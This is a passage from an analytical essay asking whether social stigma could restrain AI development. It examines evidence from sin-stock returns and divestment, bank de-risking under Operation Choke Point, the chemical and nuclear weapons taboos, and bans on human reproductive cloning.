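Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, looked for an effect of stigma on investment in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions held about 23 per cent of the shares in these "sin stocks", compared with 28 per cent in similar companies. The difference came from pension funds, universities and others whose investments are open to public scrutiny, while mutual funds and independent advisers did not avoid the shares. Between 1965 and 2006 sin stocks returned about 3 percentage points a year more than comparable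 shares, or 2.5 points without tobacco, where lawsuits may have distorted the figures.

These returns count against Miller's warning to contrarians, since people who bought into disgraced industries did better than other investors for four decades. The Conversation's *‘Sin’ stocks lure investors with high returns* describes research in which many institutions followed their "moral identity" and stayed away only until the expected returns crossed a threshold.

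Suppose a company wants to spend 10 billion dollars on a project that pays off in five years. If investors require 10 per cent a year, the project must return 10 × 1.10⁵, or about 16.1 billion dollars. If stigma raises the requirement by 3 points, to 13 per cent, it must return 10 × 1.13⁵, or about 18.4 billion, which is 14 per cent more. The company would then drop a project it expected to return 17 billion, but still go ahead with one it expected to return 25 billion. A penalty of this size stops projects that were only just worth doing, but it would hardly deter investors who expect AI to transform the economy and repay them many times over.

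Borrowing reduces the penalty. If half the money came from lenders who did not mind the stigma, the average required return would rise only to 11.5 per cent, and the project would have to return 17.2 billion. Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies relied more on debt than similar companies. They had predicted this because the public finds it harder to see who holds debt than who holds shares.

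Even the 3 points may have little to do with stigma. Blitz and Fabozzi's *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) examined alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons shares up to 2016. In its longest American series, which starts in 1963 and leaves out gambling, the shares earned 0.47 percentage points a month more than their sensitivity to the general market would predict. But in any industry, very profitable companies that invest cautiously have tended to earn higher returns, and sin companies often have both traits. When Blitz and Fabozzi allowed for these traits, the extra return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* describes a study by Richey in which a premium of 2.5 to 2.9 per cent a year fell to 0.1 per cent after a similar adjustment.

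The adjustment could be hiding some effect of stigma. A company that finds capital expensive will invest less, and one whose industry deters newcomers may earn more. But an industry with high profits can pay for much of its own growth, so this interpretation gives Miller little support either.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) calculates how much investors can raise a company's cost of capital by selling its shares for moral reasons. The sale takes no money from the company and only passes the shares to an owner who probably cares less about the harm. The effect on the share price depends on how much money the objectors have, how many companies they avoid, and how readily other investors will swap other shares for the avoided ones. In the United States, objectors hold less than 2 per cent of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided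 shares are such close substitutes for the rest that other investors will take them for only a slightly lower price. On these figures, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. The 10 billion dollar project would then have to return only about 3 million dollars more than the original 16.1 billion.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that objectors would need to hold over 80 per cent of the market for divestment to have a significant effect. They checked their calculation against changes in the index that the world's largest social index fund follows, and found that adding or removing a company had little effect on its share price. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an earlier study which found that the shareholder boycott of apartheid South Africa had little discernible effect on the companies involved, though few of them did much business there.

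Three percentage points is nearly 700 times 0.0044. This may be partly because tobacco and gambling put off more investors than the companies Berk and van Binsbergen had in mind. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that about 12 per cent of managed assets in 2001 were subject to some kind of social screen, but that is far below 80 per cent. Lawsuits and high profits probably explain much of the remaining difference.

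A young AI company raises money by selling new shares, so investors who refuse to buy them withhold money from it. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that this matters if the company's projects are profitable, because other investors will buy the shares instead. They advise people who object to a company's conduct to buy its shares and vote.

### Banks that refuse

Suppliers sometimes refuse lawful customers. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which put pressure on banks instead of pursuing disreputable businesses directly. According to the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian research organisation, the operation first targeted fraud but quickly spread to payday lenders, pawn shops, gun shops and state-licensed cannabis dispensaries. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported in *Former Top Obama Official Says Operation Choke Point Had ‘Collateral’ Consequences*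 that a New England bank turned down a former police officer who had opened a gun business, telling him by voicemail that it "no longer lends to firearms dealers".

Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, used bank supervisors' records to follow individual loans. The banks under pressure lent less to the affected firms and ended relationships with some of them. Most of these firms replaced the credit in full, on similar terms, at banks not under pressure, and overall their investment and performance did not change. In a University of Rochester article, the researchers say that such restrictions fail unless they are broad and coordinated.

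The banks in this case were responding to the government, so the case is weak evidence about how many suppliers would refuse out of disgust. It is better evidence of what happens after some refuse. An AI company could probably change its bank, lawyers or caterers as easily as a pawnbroker can change lenders. It would have far more trouble replacing its supplier of advanced chips, because very few companies make them. But these companies sell so much to AI companies that they would lose the most by refusing.

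### Disgrace and law

If one bank, investor or engineer willing to ignore the stigma is enough to keep a business going, campaigners need a law that binds everyone. Miller is right that such laws are easier to pass against something people already despise.

Tobacco partly fits his account. Most early European physicians thought it might be a medicine, and even after the American Cancer Society warned about smoking in 1947, few people knew of the link with cancer. An article in *Reader's Digest* brought it to a mass audience in 1952. In 1964 a committee under the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health official, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required warnings on packets in 1965, and a ban on broadcast advertising took effect in 1971, but cigarettes remained legal. Public alarm came before the law, but Hong and Kacperczyk date the moral disgrace of smoking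 only to the 1960s, so disgrace and regulation developed together in response to the same medical evidence.

Miller's other examples include poison gas and human cloning, whose histories need a closer look. He also notes that many US states legalised cannabis as disapproval of it faded from the 1960s. The law can also protect disreputable businesses. Operation Choke Point ended in 2017 after members of Congress criticised it and lawsuits accused regulators of intimidation. AI companies would have at least as many defenders as payday lenders.

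### Industries that flourish anyway

Some of Miller's readers objected that pornography, gambling and cybercrime flourish even though many people despise them. One thought that stigma would seriously hinder AI only if it were as universal as the stigma on incest, and a researcher could hardly find anyone willing to discuss the subject. Another argued that AI is too broad for people to condemn as a whole, and that they would instead blame the makers of killer robots or offensive pornography, with respectable AI companies joining in.

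Miller answered that pornography needs very little of what stigma could take away. A producer can make a video with a couple of performers, a crew of two or three, a property rented for the day and a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment. He thought an AI developer might need skilled staff, cloud computing, a long lease and tens of millions of dollars, which is far less than a frontier model now costs. When his critic pointed to Pornhub as a large company that had prospered under stigma, Miller replied that it mostly distributes videos that other people make.

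This answer is reasonable for pornography but does not work for gambling. Casinos need large buildings, licences and bank accounts, and gambling companies sell their shares on public stock markets. Weapons manufacturers also find the capital and skilled engineers they need. Miller accepted cybercrime as another good comparison. It takes skill at the higher levels and probably carries more stigma than pornography, yet it thrives in many countries where the government tolerates or even supports it. A government that wanted powerful AI could likewise shelter its researchers from disgrace and offer them money and honours.

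Stigma might also change who builds AI without stopping the work. Miller's critic imagined many small developers around the world replacing the large laboratories, and thought this might be safer because a few powerful people would no longer decide the direction of AI. Miller suspected that involving more people and organisations would make it more likely that one of them would build something truly dangerous, by accident or on purpose.

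## Chemical weapons: a taboo on use

The history of poison gas is more complicated than Miller's example of disgrace leading to law suggests. Diplomats banned gas shells before anyone had developed them, and armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. In the Second World War, the same countries burned each other's cities but did not use gas on the battlefields of Europe. Governments continued to make and store gas throughout this period, and they did not agree to give it up until the 1990s.

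### A ban that came before the weapon

The rule against poison is much older than gas weapons. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* (nonproliferation-elearning.eu) traces the earliest recorded prohibition to the Manusmrti, a Hindu legal text more than 2,000 years old. European kings may have had a selfish reason to support the rule, since rivals often killed them by poisoning their food. Price (1995) notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* that the rule was so well established by 1899, when the leading powers met at The Hague to write down the laws of war, that delegates adopted it without real discussion.

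The same conference produced a declaration against projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases. Price, in an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, called this ban "almost a throwaway" that delegates accepted because none of them had such a weapon to lose. People usually condemn a new weapon after someone has used it, as they did with the crossbow and the submarine. In *Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 chapter, Price and Tannenwald suggest that the gas ban may have eventually succeeded mainly because it came early.

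It failed at first. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches, which got around the declaration because a cylinder is not a projectile. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than shattering men with artillery. The French at first forbade their own troops to fire shells containing phosgene, a deadlier gas, but lifted the ban when the battle of Verdun looked critical in February 1916. BackStory repeats estimates that 40 per cent of artillery shells carried chemicals by the end of the war.

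The next ban owed a good deal to exaggerated claims by supporters of gas. After the war, American and British chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments feared being closed, so both exaggerated what gas could do. In 1921 the *New York Times*, relying on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, claimed in a headline that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas repeated the same stories, and the frightened public wanted to be rid of the weapon. By 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming the feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

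At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts advised governments to forbid gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians, the same limit they might place on high explosives. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a complete ban on its use. The other delegates agreed partly because they thought they were repeating an old rule, and partly because the rule would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical war. The treaty never came into force because France objected to its provisions on submarines, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. They had met to discuss the arms trade and did not think they had the authority to create a new prohibition, so they presented the Protocol as confirming an existing one.

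Price calls his history a "genealogy", a term he takes from Nietzsche, because it traces a moral rule back to accidents and power struggles that people have since forgotten. He gives little weight to the idea that gas is especially horrible. Soldiers can protect themselves against gas better than against most modern weapons, and he told BackStory that the war novel *All Quiet on the Western Front* singled out the tank as the new monster.

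Accident explains the timing and wording of the bans better than it explains why gas was so easy to condemn. During the Crimean War in the 1850s, the British rejected a plan to choke the enemy with smoke from ships because they thought no honourable combatant could use it. In 1899 the American delegation, which opposed the ban on gas shells, noticed that others were starting to attach "odium" to its position. The lobbyists of the 1920s could hardly have caused such a panic unless people already found poison repellent.

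### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Many people expected the Second World War to be fought with chemical weapons. Germany used gas to murder people in its camps, and Japan used it against the Chinese, but the Axis powers and the Western Allies did not use it against each other in battle. Historians usually give three reasons: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and their publics abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Sceptics add that gas was never a very good weapon.

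Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for why gas was not used in Europe, where both sides had it, but a poor one for the Pacific. Japanese soldiers were holding out in caves and tunnels, and American tests found that gas would be effective against them. Some assessors thought it was the most promising weapon for the job. The United States still did not use gas, although Price and Tannenwald argue that the country had no need to fear retaliation in kind.

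This is their best case, though it is less clear-cut than they suggest. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, an American gas attack in the Pacific might have given Germany an excuse to use gas in Europe. President Roosevelt, who firmly opposed gas, had died in April, and propaganda that demonised the Japanese had made using gas more acceptable to much of the American public. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using it that year. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, treats the proposal as a conflict between norms, much like Tetlock's tragic trade-offs. Marshall also had a duty to his own soldiers, many of whom would have died invading Japan. Japan surrendered before the invasion, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have survived an invasion.

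Price and Tannenwald list other wars in which one side could have used gas without fearing gas attacks in return, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Vietnam is a doubtful example because American forces used tear gas and defoliants there, though they denied that this was chemical warfare. Even without Vietnam, the list suggests that something besides fear of retaliation held armies back. But that fear also mattered, since between the First World War and 1996, when Price and Tannenwald were writing, armies had used gas only against enemies who could not respond with it.

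Price and Tannenwald also ask why leaders feared gas more than other forms of retaliation. In the Second World War, governments bombed cities with incendiaries and torpedoed merchant ships, knowing that the enemy could do the same to them. But they were too afraid of gas to use it first, and Price and Tannenwald think this was because diplomats had already singled it out. Hughes's complete ban probably helped by setting a clear limit on gas when there was none on bombing.

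The argument that gas had little military value has some merit. Gas depends on the wind and is hard to transport, and well-equipped troops had, if anything, less to fear from it in the 1920s than in 1918. But American naval advisers believed their country would lose a material advantage if everyone gave up gas. Price and Tannenwald add that people recognised how useful it would have been at Dunkirk, on D-Day and in the Pacific islands. Like Maas, they warn against assuming that a weapon was useless because it went unused. Still, armies could rely on high explosives instead, so they did not lose a war by giving up gas, and it was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up bombers would have been.

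### Were the armies unready because of the taboo?

In *Which norms matter?* (1997), a study of interwar norms, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributed the lack of preparation for gas warfare to the culture of military organisations. Armies neglect weapons that do not suit their habits and beliefs about how to fight. Gas also made extra work for supply officers, and many commanders doubted its value. If this explanation is right, the generals would have neglected gas even if nobody had thought it disgraceful.

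Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo was partly responsible for the neglect. In the BackStory interview, Price says that when the US Army asked for money for gas, Roosevelt refused because the country was not supposed to use it. The army then felt less well equipped than its enemy and did not want to start a chemical war. German officers, meanwhile, thought Germany had fallen behind. Legal restraints were also at least part of the reason Germany gave chemical weapons low priority.

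This argument describes how disgrace could affect a technology years before anyone has to decide whether to use it, and some evidence from two countries supports it. But it does not show that the taboo mattered more than military culture. Price and Tannenwald say that armies often resist new weapons but rarely abstain from them altogether, so something else must have restrained the use of gas. To establish that, they would need to compare gas with weapons that armies disliked but nobody condemned, and they acknowledge that they did not study weapons without a taboo.

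They also reject measuring how much of the restraint came from the norm and how much from other causes, because they think the norm gave the other causes their force. That may be true, but it makes their claim difficult to test. If fear of retaliation and lack of preparation both count as partial effects of the taboo, almost any motive for not using gas can be evidence for it. But they conclude only that armies would have used more gas without the taboo, and that the taboo alone would not have stopped them. The evidence from the Pacific and from Roosevelt's refusal of funds supports this narrower conclusion.

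Luck also helped the taboo. Price notes that the absence of gas from the Second World War later became an argument against gas. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, speakers took the fact that even Hitler had not used gas as proof of how reprehensible it was, though nobody present knew why he hadn't.

### "Civilized" enemies

Price thinks the taboo drew much of its strength from ideas about "civilized" nations. The 1899 declaration applied only to wars between the states that had signed it. Helping to regulate war was one way for a state to be recognized as civilized. A state that used gas on another civilized state risked losing that status, but people outside this group had much less protection.

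Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and an Italian newspaper said Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation. The attacks led some people to expect gas in the next European war. Others, including the US military, thought they could learn little from a colonial war against an unprepared enemy. Other governments largely ignored Japan's use of gas in China, but when reports suggested that gas might be used in Spain, Britain sent diplomats to warn both sides. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, also invoked civilization when he defended his country's use of gas in 1988, saying, "You are living on a civilized continent."

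This explains the uneven outrage better than it explains every decision not to use gas. France did not use it in its colonial wars in Indochina and Algeria, although many French officials did not regard their opponents as equals. American propaganda did not portray the Japanese as equals either, yet the United States did not use gas against them. Perhaps by then a government's view of itself influenced the decision more than its view of the enemy.

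### Arsenals under a ban

The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of gas but not research, production or storage. Most states also reserved the right to use gas against anyone who broke the protocol, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first. A government could keep this promise and still make as much gas as it liked, on the grounds that it needed to deter others.

The taboo that had limited funding for gas weapons in the 1930s did not prevent governments from making and stockpiling them during the Cold War. When the Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to declare their stocks, eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and 417,833 munitions, containers and other items, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu. Most of this was Russian or American.

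The ban on production took decades. A conference in the 1930s might have produced one, but it collapsed amid Japan's invasion of China and rearmament in Europe. American conduct in Vietnam brought the subject back to the United Nations in the 1960s. Governments agreed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1971, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, but talks on chemical weapons made little progress until the 1980s. An American draft in 1984 and Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran gave the talks new urgency. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. It forbids developing, producing and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, monitors compliance.

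Some Arab governments opposed the convention because Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. They objected to giving up one kind of weapon of mass destruction while others kept a worse kind. That objection is harder to answer than a defense of using gas, which they did not offer. A taboo on possession, unlike a taboo on first use, takes away a government's means of deterring its enemies.

On 7 July 2023, 98 years after the Geneva Protocol and 26 years after the convention came into force, the OPCW certified that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. But some undeclared weapons remained. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said its teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the former Syrian government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical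 Weapons* (2026).

The history of chemical weapons therefore provides little evidence that stigma alone can stop people from building a technology. Governments that were ashamed to use gas still employed chemists to develop it, and they gave it up only under a treaty that also bound their rivals and provided for inspections. The early bans had been easy to agree on because they did not restrict preparations for gas warfare.

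### Nuclear weapons

Governments have pursued nuclear weapons even more seriously than chemical weapons. The world's arsenals held roughly 70,000 warheads at their peak in the 1980s, but no state has used one in war since 1945. Lack of military preparation cannot explain this, because the bomb has been central to American military plans since the late 1940s.

Nuclear weapons were not always taboo. Price and Tannenwald point out that the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki continued a campaign that had already burned Japanese cities with conventional weapons, and that most Americans supported them. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any others. When they discussed how to end the Korean War, hostile public opinion seems to have worried them more than any material obstacle. They disagreed with the emerging norm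 but counted it as a drawback of using the weapons. During a crisis over two islands off the Chinese coast in 1958, State Department officials estimated how many civilians a nuclear strike there would kill, which may have made Dulles less eager for one. By the Gulf War of 1991, a senior American official could reportedly dismiss the idea of using nuclear weapons by saying, "We just don't do things like that."

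Price and Tannenwald also name several wars in which a nuclear power fought an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan, and Britain fought for the Falklands with conventional weapons. These cases resemble American restraint towards Japan and have a similar weakness as evidence. A government might hold back because it worries about precedent or because its conventional weapons are sufficient.

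The stigma has extended to peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. A 1970s proposal called for generating electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. The strategist Thomas Schelling recalled that American arms-control and energy experts unanimously dismissed the idea without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to mention. This is what Tetlock would expect of a taboo. It may also be the closest this history comes to stigma stopping a civilian technology, although the scheme might have failed on cost or engineering anyway.

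The public seems less firmly opposed to using nuclear weapons than those experts were. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published survey experiments in which Americans imagined terrorists working on a nuclear bomb at a remote laboratory, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to succeed. Sagan and Valentino later found majority support for a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it would save thousands of American soldiers, much the same trade Marshall had in mind.

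These answers suggest that many people oppose using nuclear weapons only as long as something else works nearly as well. A president might be more reluctant than a survey respondent, who does not have to give the order or live with the consequences. But the surveys weaken the idea that public disgust restrains presidents. Eisenhower believed that public opinion was against him, and that belief could restrain him whether or not it was accurate. A later president who read the polls might feel less restrained.

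A taboo on use can also make possession more respectable. Price and Tannenwald argue that the expectation of non-use helped make nuclear deterrence between the superpowers legitimate and stable, and helped justify denying the bomb to most other states. The governments that own most of the world's warheads can present themselves as responsible because they do not fire them. A company that promises to use a dangerous AI system responsibly could claim similar credit while it continues to build such systems.

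### What violators say

Governments have broken the taboo on chemical weapons several times since 1945, but Price thinks what they say about it shows that the taboo persists. In 1915 Germany defended gas as a humane weapon, and in the 1920s an American senator said it would be kinder to blind enemies for an hour than to blow them up. Iraq, by contrast, attacked Iran with gas in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war. It then said it supported the general prohibition but claimed a right to defend its territory. It did not dispute the campaigners' core claim that gas is an especially odious way to kill.

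Finnemore and Sikkink would recognise Iraq's excuse as a sign of a norm. The norm did little for the victims at the time, because other governments reacted mildly. But the attacks later led to stronger rules, including restrictions on suppliers. In 1985 a group of countries began coordinating their export controls on the materials for chemical weapons, and 42 states and the EU now belong to the group. The attacks also helped to bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention.

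Syria seemed to follow the same pattern. A gas attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed about 1,400 people. Both sides in the civil war denied responsibility, and Syria joined the convention under threat of American military action. That year, Price argued that the attack had ended up reinforcing the taboo. He observed that it had moved countries to meaningful action after a hundred thousand deaths from other weapons had failed to do so.

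Price was too optimistic about Syria. Investigators later concluded that the government kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty, and the 42 bombs show that it had also lied about what it owned. Price was right that other governments would not rush to follow its example. But Syria's denials and its signature on the treaty gave it some cover for further attacks.

The war in Ukraine involves a less deadly chemical, CS, a form of tear gas. The convention allows police to use it against crowds but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, because soldiers can drive people out of shelter with it and then shoot them. In its first report, the OPCW (2024) said two laboratories had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. It confirmed CS in further samples in 2025. It did not identify who had used the grenades, because that was outside its mandate (Arms Control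 Today, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*).

*Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian investigation, carried out with the OPCW's help and released in November 2026, was the first to connect the gas to the Russian military. It concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on Ukrainian soldiers in September 2024. Investigators traced such grenades from a state-owned factory through a military arsenal to the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of this kind and that soldiers needed medical care in about 3,000 of them. Unlike the laboratory findings, these totals do not come from an independent source.

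Russia denies using banned chemicals and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy claimed the new report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia has faced modest diplomatic consequences. In late November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop (The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). The day before, Russia had failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council, receiving 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (UA.News, *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*).

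Price's argument about denial can be tested. If the taboo were collapsing, some government would probably openly defend using gas, as Germany did in 1915. Tear gas would be the easiest chemical to defend, because police forces use it every day and the United States once insisted that using it in Vietnam was not chemical warfare. Russia has chosen to deny using tear gas, which suggests that it expects to lose something by defending its use.

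But denial shows only that a government would be embarrassed to admit its actions. Many governments also deny torture and assassination while continuing to practice both. Judging how well the taboo works requires knowing how often commanders wanted to use gas and decided against it, but those decisions seldom leave a record. If Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, soldiers have broken the rule thousands of times in a war whose leaders still say they respect it.

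## Human reproductive cloning: a taboo set early

Lawmakers began banning human cloning early, much as diplomats banned gas shells before any army had them. Germany made it a crime in 1990, six years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments went on making gas for decades, but there is no good evidence that anyone has ever made a cloned child. That makes human cloning the best candidate so far for a taboo against building a technology. However, cloning fails so often that doctors might have left it alone even if nobody had thought it disgraceful.

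### How nuclear transfer works

A clone has the same DNA in the nuclei of its cells as another individual, as identical twins do. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes how Dolly the sheep was cloned by a procedure called nuclear transfer. The researchers grew udder cells from a six-year-old ewe and deprived them of nutrients for five days until they stopped dividing. They removed the chromosomes from another sheep's egg, then used electric pulses to fuse the egg with an udder cell and to start it developing as if a sperm had fertilised it. After about six days they moved the surviving embryos into the wombs of surrogate ewes. The procedure's success surprised biologists, many of whom had believed that a specialised adult cell could not return to an embryonic state.

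With human cells, the procedure could produce either a child or stem cells. Within about a week, a cloned human egg can grow into a blastocyst, a hollow ball of roughly a hundred cells. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer this embryo to a woman's womb. In cloning for stem cells, often called therapeutic cloning, researchers take the blastocyst apart and grow cells that match the person who supplied the DNA. *Tissue engineering, stem cells, cloning, and parthenogenesis* explains that this embryo never enters a womb. The laboratory work is the same for both uses until the blastocyst forms, so progress in cloning for stem cells also brings a cloned child closer.

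### Condemnation within weeks

The Scottish team announced Dolly on 22 February 1997, according to Live Science's *20 Years After Dolly the Sheep, What Have We Learned About Cloning?* Ten days later President Clinton barred federal money from human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. The World Health Organization called the practice ethically unacceptable in May, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, took a similar position in November. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It came into force in 2001. Britain stayed out because the convention behind the protocol forbids making embryos for research. Germany also stayed out, because it considered the convention too lax.

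Britain banned human reproductive cloning in December 2001, less than three weeks after a judge ruled that existing law did not cover embryos made without fertilisation. Dozens of other countries passed bans. This did not take a long campaign like the one for women's suffrage, because hardly anyone had to be persuaded. Gallup reports that 88 per cent of Americans called human cloning morally wrong in 1997, when few of them could have thought much about it.

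Governments disagreed about cloning for stem cells. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning alone. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to forbid cloning for stem cells as well, and countries that allowed such research refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it to protect research, not because they supported reproductive cloning.

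The same dispute blocked a federal ban in the United States. The House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since. However, several states have their own bans, and in 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over any attempt to clone a human.

### People who claimed to have done it

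A few people defied the consensus. In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said he would open a cloning clinic, though he never did. Members of the Raelian movement, who believe that extraterrestrials created humanity in a laboratory, founded a company called Clonaid. A former West Virginia legislator reportedly gave about half a million dollars towards a Clonaid laboratory because he wanted a clone of his dead baby son, but he withdrew in 2001 after FDA inspectors visited. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised DNA tests but has never provided them or any other proof.

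Two fertility specialists were harder to dismiss. Severino Antinori, an Italian doctor who had helped a woman in her sixties have a baby, announced cloned pregnancies that nobody could confirm. Panos Zavos, based in Kentucky, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women without achieving a lasting pregnancy. Neither published convincing evidence.

Scientists who cloned animals were among the harshest critics of people who claimed to be cloning humans. In 2001 Ian Wilmut, who led the work on Dolly, and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch urged people not to clone humans, mainly because of what they had seen happen to cloned animals. A panel of the US National Academies recommended a legal ban in 2002 because cloning was dangerous and likely to fail, and asked for a new review within five years. Better results could in principle answer these medical objections. Scientists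 would also have shunned Clonaid for announcing a cloned baby without evidence, whatever they thought of cloning, so the treatment of the claimants is weak evidence of how strong the moral stigma was.

### How often cloning works

Most of the 277 attempts often cited for Dolly failed at a microscopic stage, so the figure does not mean that many lambs died. Wilmut and colleagues fused 277 eggs with udder cells, and only 29 grew into embryos they could transfer. Thirteen ewes received them and one gave birth. Later losses were common in the wider experiment, which also used cells from a fetus and an embryo. About 62 per cent of the fetuses seen on ultrasound did not survive, compared with an estimated 6 per cent after natural mating, and one of the eight lambs born alive died within minutes.

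Monkeys were much harder to clone. In Science News' *Baby macaques are the first primates to be cloned like Dolly*, the cloning researcher Jose Cibelli recalled that the most talented groups had tried and failed for 20 years. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced two cloned long-tailed macaques in 2018. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that their DNA came from fetal cells. When the team used cells from an adult macaque, according to Smithsonian Magazine, two babies were born but died almost immediately. The difference matters because an adult who wanted to be cloned would have only adult cells to offer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) had better results in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, producing five clones of a gene-edited macaque.

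Rhesus monkeys, a related species, needed a different approach. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues first used the standard method, and the only infant born alive died within a day. They found that cloned embryos had lost some of the chemical marks that normally silence either the mother's or the father's copy of a gene, and the placentas were overgrown and calcified. So they put the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, inside the outer layer of a fertilised embryo, which forms the placenta. One monkey made this way was still healthy after two years.

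| Animal and method | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, adult cells (Dolly) | 29 | 13 | 1 | Wilmut and colleagues |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | Axios |
| Long-tailed macaque, adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2, which died almost at once | Smithsonian Magazine |
| Long-tailed macaque, gene-edited | 325 | 65 | 5 | Liu and colleagues |
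| Rhesus monkey, standard method | 484 | 96 | 1, which died within a day | Liao and colleagues |
| Rhesus monkey, replaced placenta | 11 | 7 | 1 | Liao and colleagues |

In the four macaque and rhesus experiments that used the standard method, researchers put a total of 1,069 embryos into 224 surrogates. Ten infants were born alive, about one for every 22 surrogates, and at least three of them died within a day. The replacement method did better, but one survivor is too few to give a reliable rate. Using it on people would also mean taking apart a fertilised human embryo for every attempt.

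The early steps of cloning have worked in humans. In 2013 a team at Oregon Health & Science University grew the first stem cells from cloned human embryos, reportedly getting four lines of cells from one woman's eight eggs. Other groups have usually needed more eggs. *Chromosome microduplication in somatic cells decreases the genetic stability* (2015) describes 65 human eggs, of which 52 began to develop, 23 reached the eight-cell stage and four became blastocysts. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* (2020) describes 11 frozen eggs that yielded one blastocyst and one line of stem cells. None of these researchers tried to start a pregnancy.

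### When someone could have tried

A fertility clinic that tried to clone a person in 1997 would almost certainly have failed, even though it had human eggs, the microscopes needed to work on them and willing surrogates. In 2003, after many attempts to clone rhesus monkeys, a group led by the biologist Gerald Schatten suspected that removing a primate egg's chromosomes also removed proteins the embryo needed to divide properly. Difficulty alone could explain why there were no cloned children in those years. By 2013 a skilled team could make cloned human embryos that looked fit to transfer, and by 2018 it would have known that cloned primates could survive. So the taboo has restrained something feasible for perhaps a decade, rather than for the whole time since Dolly.

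BioEdge, a bioethics news service, quotes Mu-ming Poo, one of the scientists behind the 2018 macaque cloning, as saying that there was "now no barrier for cloning primate species" but that society would not permit the work to be extended to humans. Poo had good reason to present his method as successful and his intentions as respectable. The British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, however, called the method "very inefficient and hazardous" in remarks quoted by Medical Xpress (2018).

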